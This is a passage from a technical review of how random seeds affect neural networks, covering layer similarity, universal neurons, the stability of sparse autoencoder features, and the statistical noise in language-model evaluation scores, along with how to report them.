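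CKA also depends on the number of inputs. If the activations of both networks were unrelated Gaussian noise, comparing layers of p units on n inputs would give a CKA of about p/(p + n). With 1,000 units, that is 0.5 for 1,000 inputs and 0.01 for 100,000, so a score means little without a baseline. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work by Gröger and colleagues on the claim that different models converge on one representation. In that work, most of the apparent convergence in global similarity measures disappeared after calibration, but the models still agreed about which inputs are close neighbours.

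Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, used probes instead of CKA. They retrained the smaller Pythia language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, nine times each. With the original models, this made 50 runs, ten at each size. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the contents of the batches. For each network, they trained probes to identify seven kinds of information, including parts of speech, names and sentiment, from a weighted mix of all layers. The probes' accuracy followed much the same course for every seed, rising rapidly between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of 143,000.

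Van der Wal and colleagues show that networks trained from different seeds encode the same linguistic information about equally well. They conclude that the representations remain similar across seeds, but their test does not establish whether the networks encode the information in the same way. They trained a new probe for every network, and a new probe can find the information wherever it is in the representation. They measured angles between probes only for successive checkpoints of the same run.

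Two of the ten runs at the largest size were exceptions. Their loss jumped during training and their final accuracy was unusually low. Statistics of their weights, such as overall size and spread, had begun to differ from those of the other runs long before the accuracy fell.

### What the models predict

Networks with similar layers can still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is

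(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, this would mean that two models pick the same option 62.5% of the time. Kappa had been higher, about 0.7, near step 1,000, when the models were barely beating chance. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this early agreement arose because the models all started with the same wrong default answers.

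Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar rise and fall when comparing models' next-token probabilities. They used five seeds at each of the five PolyPythia sizes and calculated the average KL divergence between pairs of models at many points in training. For the first 16 steps, all the models gave every token nearly the same probability. Up to about step 256, the models quickly became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, while learning to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

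The models' loss fell throughout, so they got better at predicting text even while their predictions diverged. By the end, their predictions were most alike for common words and function words such as "the" and "of". For rare words, the trained models' predictions differed more than those of the untrained models, which were alike only because they were nearly uniform.

This comparison ignores everything inside the network, where models with identical predictions can still use different codes.

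### Single neurons

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations.

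With many thousands of candidate neurons, the best match will correlate somewhat with almost anything, so they needed a baseline. They replaced the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of those neurons, repeated the search, and subtracted the resulting correlation from the original one. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.8 and whose baseline is 0.2 has an excess correlation of 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

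About 1.3% of neurons counted as universal in both GPT-2-medium (1,253 of 98,304) and Pythia-160M, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2-small. Most of the universal neurons had a clear role. Some responded to a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token or to medical text, and one made the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. Universal neurons tended to activate rarely but strongly.

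The share of universal neurons does not count features that one network represents in a single neuron and another spreads over several. If one network uses the code (c, s) and the other uses the same code rotated by 45°, each neuron's best correlation is 0.71. If the second network mixes 100 independent properties equally in every neuron, the best correlation falls to 0.1. CKA is 1 in both cases, so two layers can be very similar even when few of their neurons are universal.

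Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2-small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through to 5.7% at three quarters, and over 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. They compared one pair of models at a time, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues. The share also depends on the chosen cutoff. At the last checkpoint, lowering the cutoff to 0.4 doubled the share to 11.3%, and raising it to 0.6 cut the share to 2.4%.

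Nandan and colleagues then set the output of the universal neurons to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially. Zeroing those in the first layer had by far the largest effect. Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the other neurons changed the predictions very little. That would be remarkable, since those neurons make up about 94% of the total, but the paper supports it only with charts. The result needs replication before anyone concludes that the neurons that differ between seeds hardly matter.

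Two studies from autumn 2026 found that single neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had thought. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Counting them separately matters when the two signs represent unrelated features, as in incidental polysemanticity. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

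A neuron that people can interpret may have no counterpart in a network trained with another random seed. For example, one network could have a neuron that responds to French text and another that responds to Spanish, while a second network has one neuron that responds to both languages and another that distinguishes them. All four neurons would be interpretable, but none would have an exact match in the other network.

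### Algorithms

Networks can also share a method but use different parts to carry it out. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied this in *A Toy Model of Universality*, using small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One of the groups is addition on a 113-hour clock, where 100 + 20 = 7.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network represents each number a as a rotation by k × a/113 of a full turn, for some whole number k. A rotation for a followed by one for b gives the rotation for a + b. The network then gives every possible answer c the score

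2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is correct. Any k from 1 to 56 works. Using several values of k makes the correct answer stand out more, because a wrong answer that scores well for one k usually scores worse for another.

Other groups need matrices instead of simple rotations. Mathematicians call each basic set of matrices an irreducible representation, but here it is called a "component" to avoid confusion with a network's representation. The network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and finds the answer whose matrix best fits the product.

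One such task was to combine two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings and six useful components. The simplest component, called "sign", is +1 if a reordering takes an even number of swaps and −1 if odd, so it narrows the 120 possible answers to 60. The "standard" component gives each reordering its own 4 × 4 matrix, so it can identify every reordering. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues analysed most closely, these two components explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores, and removing everything else from the scores did not hurt performance.

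Over 50 seeds, the components that networks learned most often were sign and standard. Three others appeared less often, and the sixth never appeared. Most networks used two components but some used more, and the order in which they learned them varied. Networks learned standard more often than another component of the same size that would have performed better with equally large weights, so efficiency alone does not explain which components networks learn. Chughtai and colleagues examined seven groups and two network designs, and found the same general method in all of them.

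These differences go beyond relabelling. On the 113-hour clock, the rotations for 0 and 1 are almost the same if k = 1 but almost opposite if k = 56. Over all 113 hours, the CKA between these two codes is exactly 0, although a network can use the same method with either code and get the same answers. CKA therefore does not measure how similar two networks' algorithms are.

Analyzing the algorithms that networks learn also has a limitation, because it depends on a person's interpretation of what the network computes. Stander and colleagues have since argued that networks trained to compose permutations (reorderings) rely on subgroups instead, so the method they were thought to share is in dispute.

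### Aligning two networks

Comparing networks unit by unit requires deciding which unit in one corresponds to which unit in the other. A common approach is to measure the similarity of every possible pair and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. This can differ from giving each unit its nearest match, as in this example with two units per network:

| | Unit B1 | Unit B2 |
|---|---|---|
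| Unit A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unit A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

B1 is the nearest match for both A1 and A2. Pairing B1 with A1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of only 1.0. The best pairing matches A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing of n units in roughly n³ steps. For 512 units that is about 130 million steps, which is far more practical than trying every ordering.

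The experimenter then reorders the units of the second network, along with their connections, to match the first. For the two versions of the |x| network that differ only in unit order, this makes all the weights identical and removes the loss barrier.

Reordering neurons can undo only differences in their order. This limit may explain why reordering did not lower the barriers in Kwok and colleagues' image classifiers. Reordering also can't turn a rotated code back into the original, or a clock network with k = 56 into one with k = 1.

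### The reading tool's own randomness

Researchers who want to find features spread over many neurons often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE takes a vector of activations x from a trained model and rebuilds it as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. The encoder computes the strengths and the decoder holds the directions. An SAE usually has many more features than x has dimensions, but only a few are present at a time. The common TopK design keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

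An SAE is itself a trained network with random starting weights. If two SAEs learn from the activations of one finished model, using the same data in the same order, a disagreement between them is not evidence of randomness in the model's training, because the model and its activations are the same for both.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired the features of two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%.

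When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one occurred in none of the other eight, so training another SAE still added many new features. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in the titles of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore miss features that a person would consider meaningful.

### Why the percentages range from 1 to 92

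*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, states that often fewer than half of an SAE's features stay the same across seeds. Individual results vary much more widely. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) matched under 4% of features, while *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) matched up to 91.8%. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) matched less than 2% with ordinary training. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues ran the largest experiment, training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026).

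| Study | Model that the SAEs were trained on | Features per SAE | Share matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | About 75% |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 256 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 3.4% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Under 2% |
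| Borobia and colleagues | Three models with 1 to 2 billion weights | 8 per activation dimension | 1.1–3.9% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text-embedding models | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text-embedding models | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text-embedding models | 32,768 | 54.5% |

The rule for what counts as a match can change the result greatly. In a test on handwritten digits, Jedryszek and Crook found that 48% of features had a counterpart with a similar decoder direction, but only 1.7% matched in the same SAEs under Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which also requires the encoder directions to match. Requiring one-to-one pairs matters much less. Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same set of matched features with and without that requirement. Lim and colleagues counted a feature only if it reappeared in both of two other SAEs. If each feature had an independent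 80% chance of reappearing in each SAE, this rule would count only 64% of features.

Lowering the similarity threshold increases the number of matches, but all of these studies use 0.7 as their standard threshold, so it doesn't explain the differences between them. A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45°. This is much closer than chance, since random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.035 in size. When Peng and colleagues compared the features of two embedding models by how similarly the features responded to texts, they found about 11,000 matches at a threshold of 0.7 and 27,000 at 0.5.

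Wider SAEs have a lower share of matched features, most clearly in the results of Peng and colleagues. The number of matches still rises with width, from about 470 of 512 features to 3,560 of 4,096 and 17,900 of 32,768. Their explanation is that an SAE first finds the features most common in the data, and a wider one finds these again and adds rarer features, which the data determine less well. In line with this, about 70% of the features in their SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 features.

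Researchers disagree about what the instability means. Paulo and Belrose take it as evidence that SAEs do not uncover one universal set of features, and describe SAEs as diverging with scale. Peng and colleagues prove that if every activation vector is an exact sum of a few features from a fixed list, and the data contain varied enough combinations of them, then that list is the only efficient one. The persistence of common features supports Peng and colleagues' view, but it doesn't establish that activations are exact sums. Peng and colleagues also tested only embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and not the internal layers of a language model.

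The more features an SAE can use at once (k), the less stable its features are. Lim and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256. At k = 256, nearly four fifths of the features were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. This is probably because a larger k allows more ways to divide the same vector into features.

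Longer training makes SAEs agree more. Lim and colleagues considered only features that reappeared in both of the other SAEs or in neither. The share that reappeared in both rose from 15% after training on 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. Borobia and colleagues trained their SAEs on only 1.5 million tokens of text, repeated dozens of times. They attribute their low match rate to the large number of possible decompositions, but the small amount of data seems a more likely cause, because their SAEs had fewer features per dimension than those of Lim and colleagues.

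Another of their results suggests the same thing. They compared SAEs trained on an intact model with SAEs trained on a version with some of the weights removed. When they removed few weights, more than half of the features usually matched, compared with under 4% for two SAEs trained on the same intact model with different seeds. The paper's use of one reference seed suggests that the SAEs in the first comparison had the same starting weights. If so, many features may have matched because they stayed close to where they started.

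Starting from the same weights can also make SAEs look more reproducible than they are. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained SAEs with a new seed and data order and found that 84% of features had a similarity of at least 0.9 to the feature with the same index in the first SAE. Over 99.5% of the best matches had the same index. Independent starting weights would not produce this, so the two SAEs almost certainly started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose point out a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, in which every SAE started from the same seed.

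These factors don't account for everything. In the third layer of Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features matched, while Jedryszek and Crook found that fewer than 10% did, even when they compared only decoder directions. Jedryszek and Crook's SAEs were twice as wide, but this alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. When they added a penalty on large weights, the strictly shared portion rose to about 35% of the surviving features. The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the features, so much of the gain may come from having a smaller SAE.

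### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. Each had 16,384 features, used 64 at a time and was trained on a billion tokens. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match, meaning a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of them. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs (about 52% of features) and unstable if it had a match in at most 5% (10% of features).

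Removing unstable features did little harm. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of stable features and sets of unstable features four times as large, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Deleting the stable features damaged the reconstruction of activations and the model's next-token predictions much more. Unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones.

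Although the unstable features differed from one SAE to another, together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Suppose, for example, that some activations vary within a plane. One SAE might represent them with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each direction is 60° from the nearest direction in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the features match. But either set can represent every point in the plane.

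Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, of which 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear because the unstable features spread over an effective 450 to 500 of its 768 dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap a great deal anyway. Still, the main directions of the unstable features in one SAE described the unstable features in other SAEs almost as well as those SAEs' own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE also worked nearly as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that some unstable features may have other causes.

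Features that match appear to be the same feature. In the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained with k = 64 or 128, the activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while a feature's activations had almost no correlation with those of its second-best match. They could also predict fairly well from a single SAE which features would reappear. Having other features that pointed in similar directions was the best sign that a feature would reappear, though Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

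More training doesn't remove all the instability. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. An older design, which penalises the total strength of the features instead of keeping only the k strongest, reduced the unstable share to less than 1% but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often across runs. After brief further training, these SAEs were more stable than ordinary ones and nearly as accurate.

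### Untrained networks as a control

Researchers often judge SAE features by automatic interpretation. One language model describes a feature based on texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high score.

A 2025 study by Heap and colleagues applied SAEs to untrained transformers with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the features still received plausible automatic interpretations. Even an untrained transformer gives each token its own random vector and carries some of that information through its layers, so an SAE can find a direction that is active for one word. A description such as "the word 'lion'" will then predict well when that direction is active. A high interpretability score therefore shows that a feature follows a recognisable pattern in the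 text, but that pattern may not come from anything the network learned.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control with an untrained GPT-2 and also measured how many features reappeared across SAE seeds. Many features again had high interpretation scores, but the share that reappeared fell sharply. With the trained GPT-2, a large group of features reappeared over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Reappearance therefore distinguished the trained network from the untrained one, which automatic interpretation alone did not do. The test held GPT-2's weights fixed, so it doesn't show whether a GPT-2 trained from another seed would have the same stable features.

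## What each source does to evaluation scores

An evaluation score can describe one trained model or the training method that produced it. If the claim is that a particular model solves 62% of the problems, the randomness of training adds no uncertainty to the score, because the model's weights are already fixed. Testing whether one training method beats another takes several training runs, because that claim covers all the models each method could have produced.

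### The variance of a score

If the sources act independently, their variances add up:

variance of the score = choice of questions + token sampling + rounding + test environment + training seed

The last term covers randomness in training, and it is zero for a claim about one model. For a claim about a training recipe, it has to cover all the sources of that randomness together, because Summers and Dinneen found that their separate effects can't simply be summed. Rounding matters mainly under greedy decoding. When a model samples its tokens, rounding changes the probabilities far too little to be noticeable against the variation from sampling.

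Suppose a model solves half the questions in a large pool with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and a test draws 100 of them at random. The expected score is 50%. Each question's probability is 0.4 away from that average, so the choice of questions contributes a variance of 0.4²/100 = 0.0016. Each answer has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so randomness in the answers contributes 0.09/100 = 0.0009. These variances correspond to standard deviations of 4 and 3 percentage points. The standard error of the score, which is its standard deviation over repeated tests, is therefore √(4² + 3²) = 5 points.

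| Test | From the choice of questions (points) | From sampling (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one answer each | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 questions, ten answers each | 4 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 questions, one answer each | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Ten answers to each of 100 questions take as much computing as one answer to each of 1,000, but the 1,000-question test is far more precise. Someone who cares only about these 100 questions, such as a fixed list of bugs, can ignore the 4 points of error that come from the choice of questions. The standard error is then 3 points with one answer per question and 0.9 points with ten.

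Ten answers to each of 100 questions would give a standard error of 4.1 points for new questions and 0.9 for the same questions. Pooling the answers as 1,000 independent results would give 1.6, which is too small for new questions and too large for the same ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They gave 16 language models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. For a typical model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same ones. Even with a correct analysis that compared models on the same problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate.

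Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited runs could narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. In about 80% of cases, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five, so there was little variation between runs to average out. They used a temperature of 0.3, and higher temperatures or more borderline problems would produce more variation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) examines a creative task, listing unusual uses for plastic bottles, and attributes 11% to 34% of the variance in scores to differences between a model's repeated answers to the same prompt.

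Writing and checking a new question may cost much more than generating another answer. If a question costs c_q and an answer costs c_a, the most precise test for a given budget uses about

√((sampling variance / question variance) × (c_q / c_a))

answers per question. In the worked example this is 0.75 × √(c_q/c_a), so if a question costs 16 times as much as an answer, the best number is three.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

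A comparison of two models is much more precise if both answer the same questions. If A and B are their scores,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance between two models' scores is zero if they answer different questions, but usually positive if they answer the same ones, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other.

The model in the worked example can be compared with a slightly better one, which solves the easy questions with probability 0.95 and the hard ones with probability 0.15. The second model's probability is 5 percentage points higher on every question, so when both are tested on the same questions, the choice of questions doesn't affect the difference between their scores and only sampling noise remains. The table shows this example beside typical figures that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives for HumanEval,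 a test of 164 programming problems.

| Comparison | Standard error in the example (points) | Standard error on HumanEval (points) | Smallest significant difference on HumanEval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 7.1 | 6 | 11 |
| Different questions, averaged answers (ten in the example) | 5.8 | 4 | 8 |
| Same questions, one answer each | 4.2 | 4 | 8 |
| Same questions, averaged answers (ten in the example) | 1.3 | 1–2 | 2–4 |

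In the example, averaging barely improves the comparison when the questions differ, but it cuts the error by two thirds when they are the same. Real models don't find exactly the same questions hard, so some question noise remains. Wang measured this noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that it was typically smaller than the sampling noise. On MATH500, it was usually less than half as large.

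This explains why Wang recommends averaging while Zhou and colleagues found that it gains little. Adding questions is the better way to measure how good one model is. Researchers who want to know which of two similar models is better should give both the same questions and average several answers to each.

Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, to compare two training runs that began from the same checkpoint. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference between the runs. Pairing the results put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

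### Re-tests of reasoning and agent scores

Some reported progress in language model reasoning looked larger than it was because the benchmarks had few problems. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small reasoning models with 20 sampling seeds each. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds, although the weights stayed the same, and they varied most on AIME'24, which has only 30 problems. The paper reports these figures as standard deviations, but the standard deviation for 30 independent answers can't exceed 9.1 points, so the largest figures are probably ranges.

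For models with 1.5 billion weights, the gains reported for several reinforcement-learning methods fell entirely within the spread of the starting model's scores across runs. Fine-tuning on worked solutions gave more reliable gains. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs when the test is as small as the ones used in these comparisons.

Tests of agents have more questions but longer answers. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran every combination of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times on SWE-bench Verified, collecting 60,000 agent runs in total. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points across combinations, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

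These figures don't include variation from the choice of tasks, since every run used the same 500. For example, one agent solved 34.4% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If each run used a new random sample of 500 tasks, the standard error of a single run's score would be 2.1 points. The choice of tasks therefore contributes about 1.5 points of its own, since the two sources add as variances.

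If the standard deviation between runs is σ and the true difference between two agents is Δ, each agent needs about

16 × (σ/Δ)²

runs for an 80% chance of finding the difference significant at the 5% level. With σ = 1.5 points, that is 9 runs for a difference of 2 points and 36 for a difference of 1 point.

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each setup in *ReasonBENCH* 30 times. On a question-answering test, the best reasoning strategy outscored the runner-up in only 77% of runs, so comparing one run of each would have ranked them wrongly, or tied them, nearly a quarter of the time.

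### The test environment

An agent's score also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The benchmark recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. Anthropic's engineers first enforced these amounts strictly, so that the system killed a task as soon as it exceeded them, then loosened the limits in steps.

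| Resource limit | Tasks that failed because of infrastructure | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they let agents use methods that had been impossible. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a lot of standard software, which under tight limits exhausted the memory before they had written any code. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed little memory. The limit therefore affects which skills the test measures. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

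A memory limit is a fixed setting, so it shifts the score of every run in the same direction. A laboratory could repeat its test a hundred times, report a tiny standard error and still differ by 6 points from another laboratory with a different limit. Only the parts of the environment that change between runs, such as network delays, belong in the variance sum. Anthropic noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day but did not measure the effect, and it suggests spreading runs over several days. It also recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

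Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since adopted this method. For version 4.0, they recalibrated the resources, gave every task an eight-hour time limit, repaired 19 tasks and removed 8. The version number now also shows whether old results are still valid. If the first digit changes, agents have to run again. If the second changes, only the grading has to be redone, and if the third changes, the old scores still stand.

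Defects in the tasks can also shift scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points, though the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed. Rankings from a single laboratory may therefore be more trustworthy than the scores.

### Comparing training recipes

The uncertainty in a training recipe's score must include variation between training seeds, which can be the largest source of variation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. With greedy decoding on the same 1,000 questions, the three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The lowest-scoring model also failed to answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

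Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks interpreting differences between recipes, but the largest, 6.3 points, was smaller than the 7.7-point difference between two seeds. The usual margin of error for a test of this size, ±3.4 points, accounts only for the choice of questions. They estimate that confirming the 6.3-point difference with 90% power would take about 11 training runs per recipe, and confirming a 3.2-point difference would take about 40.

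Those estimates use a standard deviation of 4.4 points, calculated from three runs. Even if the scores were normally distributed, those runs would be compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 28 points.

Other recipes vary much less:

- *Code generation.* In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), reinforcement-learning runs of a 32-billion-weight model had a standard deviation below 0.5 points over three seeds. For a 7-billion-weight model it was about 0.7 to 1.0.
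- *Questions about images.* *PRIOR* (2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning, with three seeds each. One averaged 69.58% with a standard deviation of 0.19 points, the other 67.47% with 1.08, and the first won in every run.
- *Search agents.* *SD-Search* (2026) trained three methods with five seeds each. Two of them averaged 42.8% and 42.9%, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.7 points, so the experiment can't separate them. The third averaged 40.4%.

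The standard deviation across seeds in the search experiment was 0.6 to 1.0 points on large tests but 2.2 to 2.8 on a test with 125 questions. Much of the spread on a small test may come from borderline questions, as Jordan found for image classifiers, and would average out on a larger test.

Scores from different seeds are also not always spread symmetrically. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, an October 2026 study of image classifiers and forecasting models, trained each of 186 setups with 100 seeds. Of the 122 distributions it analysed, 39 departed substantially from a bell curve, and 37 of those came from forecasting. Forecasting models averaged 2.8 unusually bad runs per 100 and image classifiers averaged 1.0, compared with the fewer than 0.5 expected from a bell curve under the same definition.

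If 2.8% of runs are unusually bad, an experimenter who trains three models has only about an 8% chance of seeing one. The study found no reliable link between average performance and spread for image classifiers and only a moderate one for forecasting, so the average can't replace looking at the spread. It tested no language models, but the single bad run in the Greek experiment suggests that fine-tuning them can also produce unusually bad runs. Publishing the score of every run is therefore more informative than publishing only a mean and a standard deviation.

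### Greedy decoding or averaged samples

Many evaluators use greedy decoding because it seems to remove the variation from sampling, but it tests only one possible output per problem. Suppose the first word of a solution determines the method, and the model assigns 40% probability to a word that leads to a wrong answer and 30% to each of two words that lead to the right one. Greedy decoding always picks the 40% word and fails, while sampling solves the problem 60% of the time.

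The total uncertainty may not fall either. If greedy decoding always solved the easy half of the questions in the worked example and never the hard half, the sampling error would drop from 3 points to zero, but the error from the choice of questions would rise from 4 points to 5. Wang observed this shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where sampling noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise dominated at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

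On ordinary servers, greedy scores vary from run to run. In agent experiments, Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperatures. Two of their greedy runs on one bug were identical for 93 tokens before one continued with "search" and the other with "check". The first run searched only the file presumed to contain the fault and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. Potatmitis and colleagues also found about as much spread at temperature 0 as at 0.7.

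Greedy decoding can also change the average score. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while another scored about the same at both. A greedy score can badly underestimate how well a model performs when people use it with sampling.

For most purposes, averaging several samples at the settings people will use is better than greedy decoding. The average estimates the performance users will get, and its error is easy to calculate. Sampling is sometimes the only option, since 33 of the 205 models in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) offer no control over temperature. Each sample needs its own seed, or some may be copies. Greedy decoding remains useful for debugging, especially on a server with deterministic kernels, where a changed answer points to a changed model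 or prompt.

An average can hide how reliable a model is. The agent that solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure matters to someone who can check the results and retry, and the 15.5% figure to someone who has to rely on every attempt.

### What to report

*Inference for Reasoning Models* distinguishes between reproducing the same text, the same results on each task and the same average. Only the first requires controlling every random draw and rounding difference. The table lists what others need to repeat a score exactly or statistically.

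| | To repeat the score exactly | To repeat it statistically |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact weights and number format | The model version and number format |
| Questions | Every prompt, including inserted text such as the date | The benchmark version and the prompt template |
| Sampling | Decoding settings and a seed for each request | Decoding settings and the number of answers per question |
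| Rounding | Software versions, GPU type and number, and either deterministic kernels or recorded batch shapes | The program that ran the model |
| Environment | Recorded tool results, or a saved copy of the environment | Resource and time limits, how the system enforced them, and the share of infrastructure failures |
| Scoring | The scoring code | The length limit, the share of answers it cut off, and the rule for extracting answers |
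| Training, for recipes | Code, data, all seeds and deterministic arithmetic | The number of training runs and the score of each |

Some of these settings involve no randomness but can change scores more than all the noise does. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on school mathematics problems with a limit of 8 tokens per answer and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Three rules for extracting the final number from the same set of answers gave scores from 54.59% to 90.37%. The book also cites a survey in which one model's accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five programs for running it. Among papers that released no code, only about 36% named the program they used.

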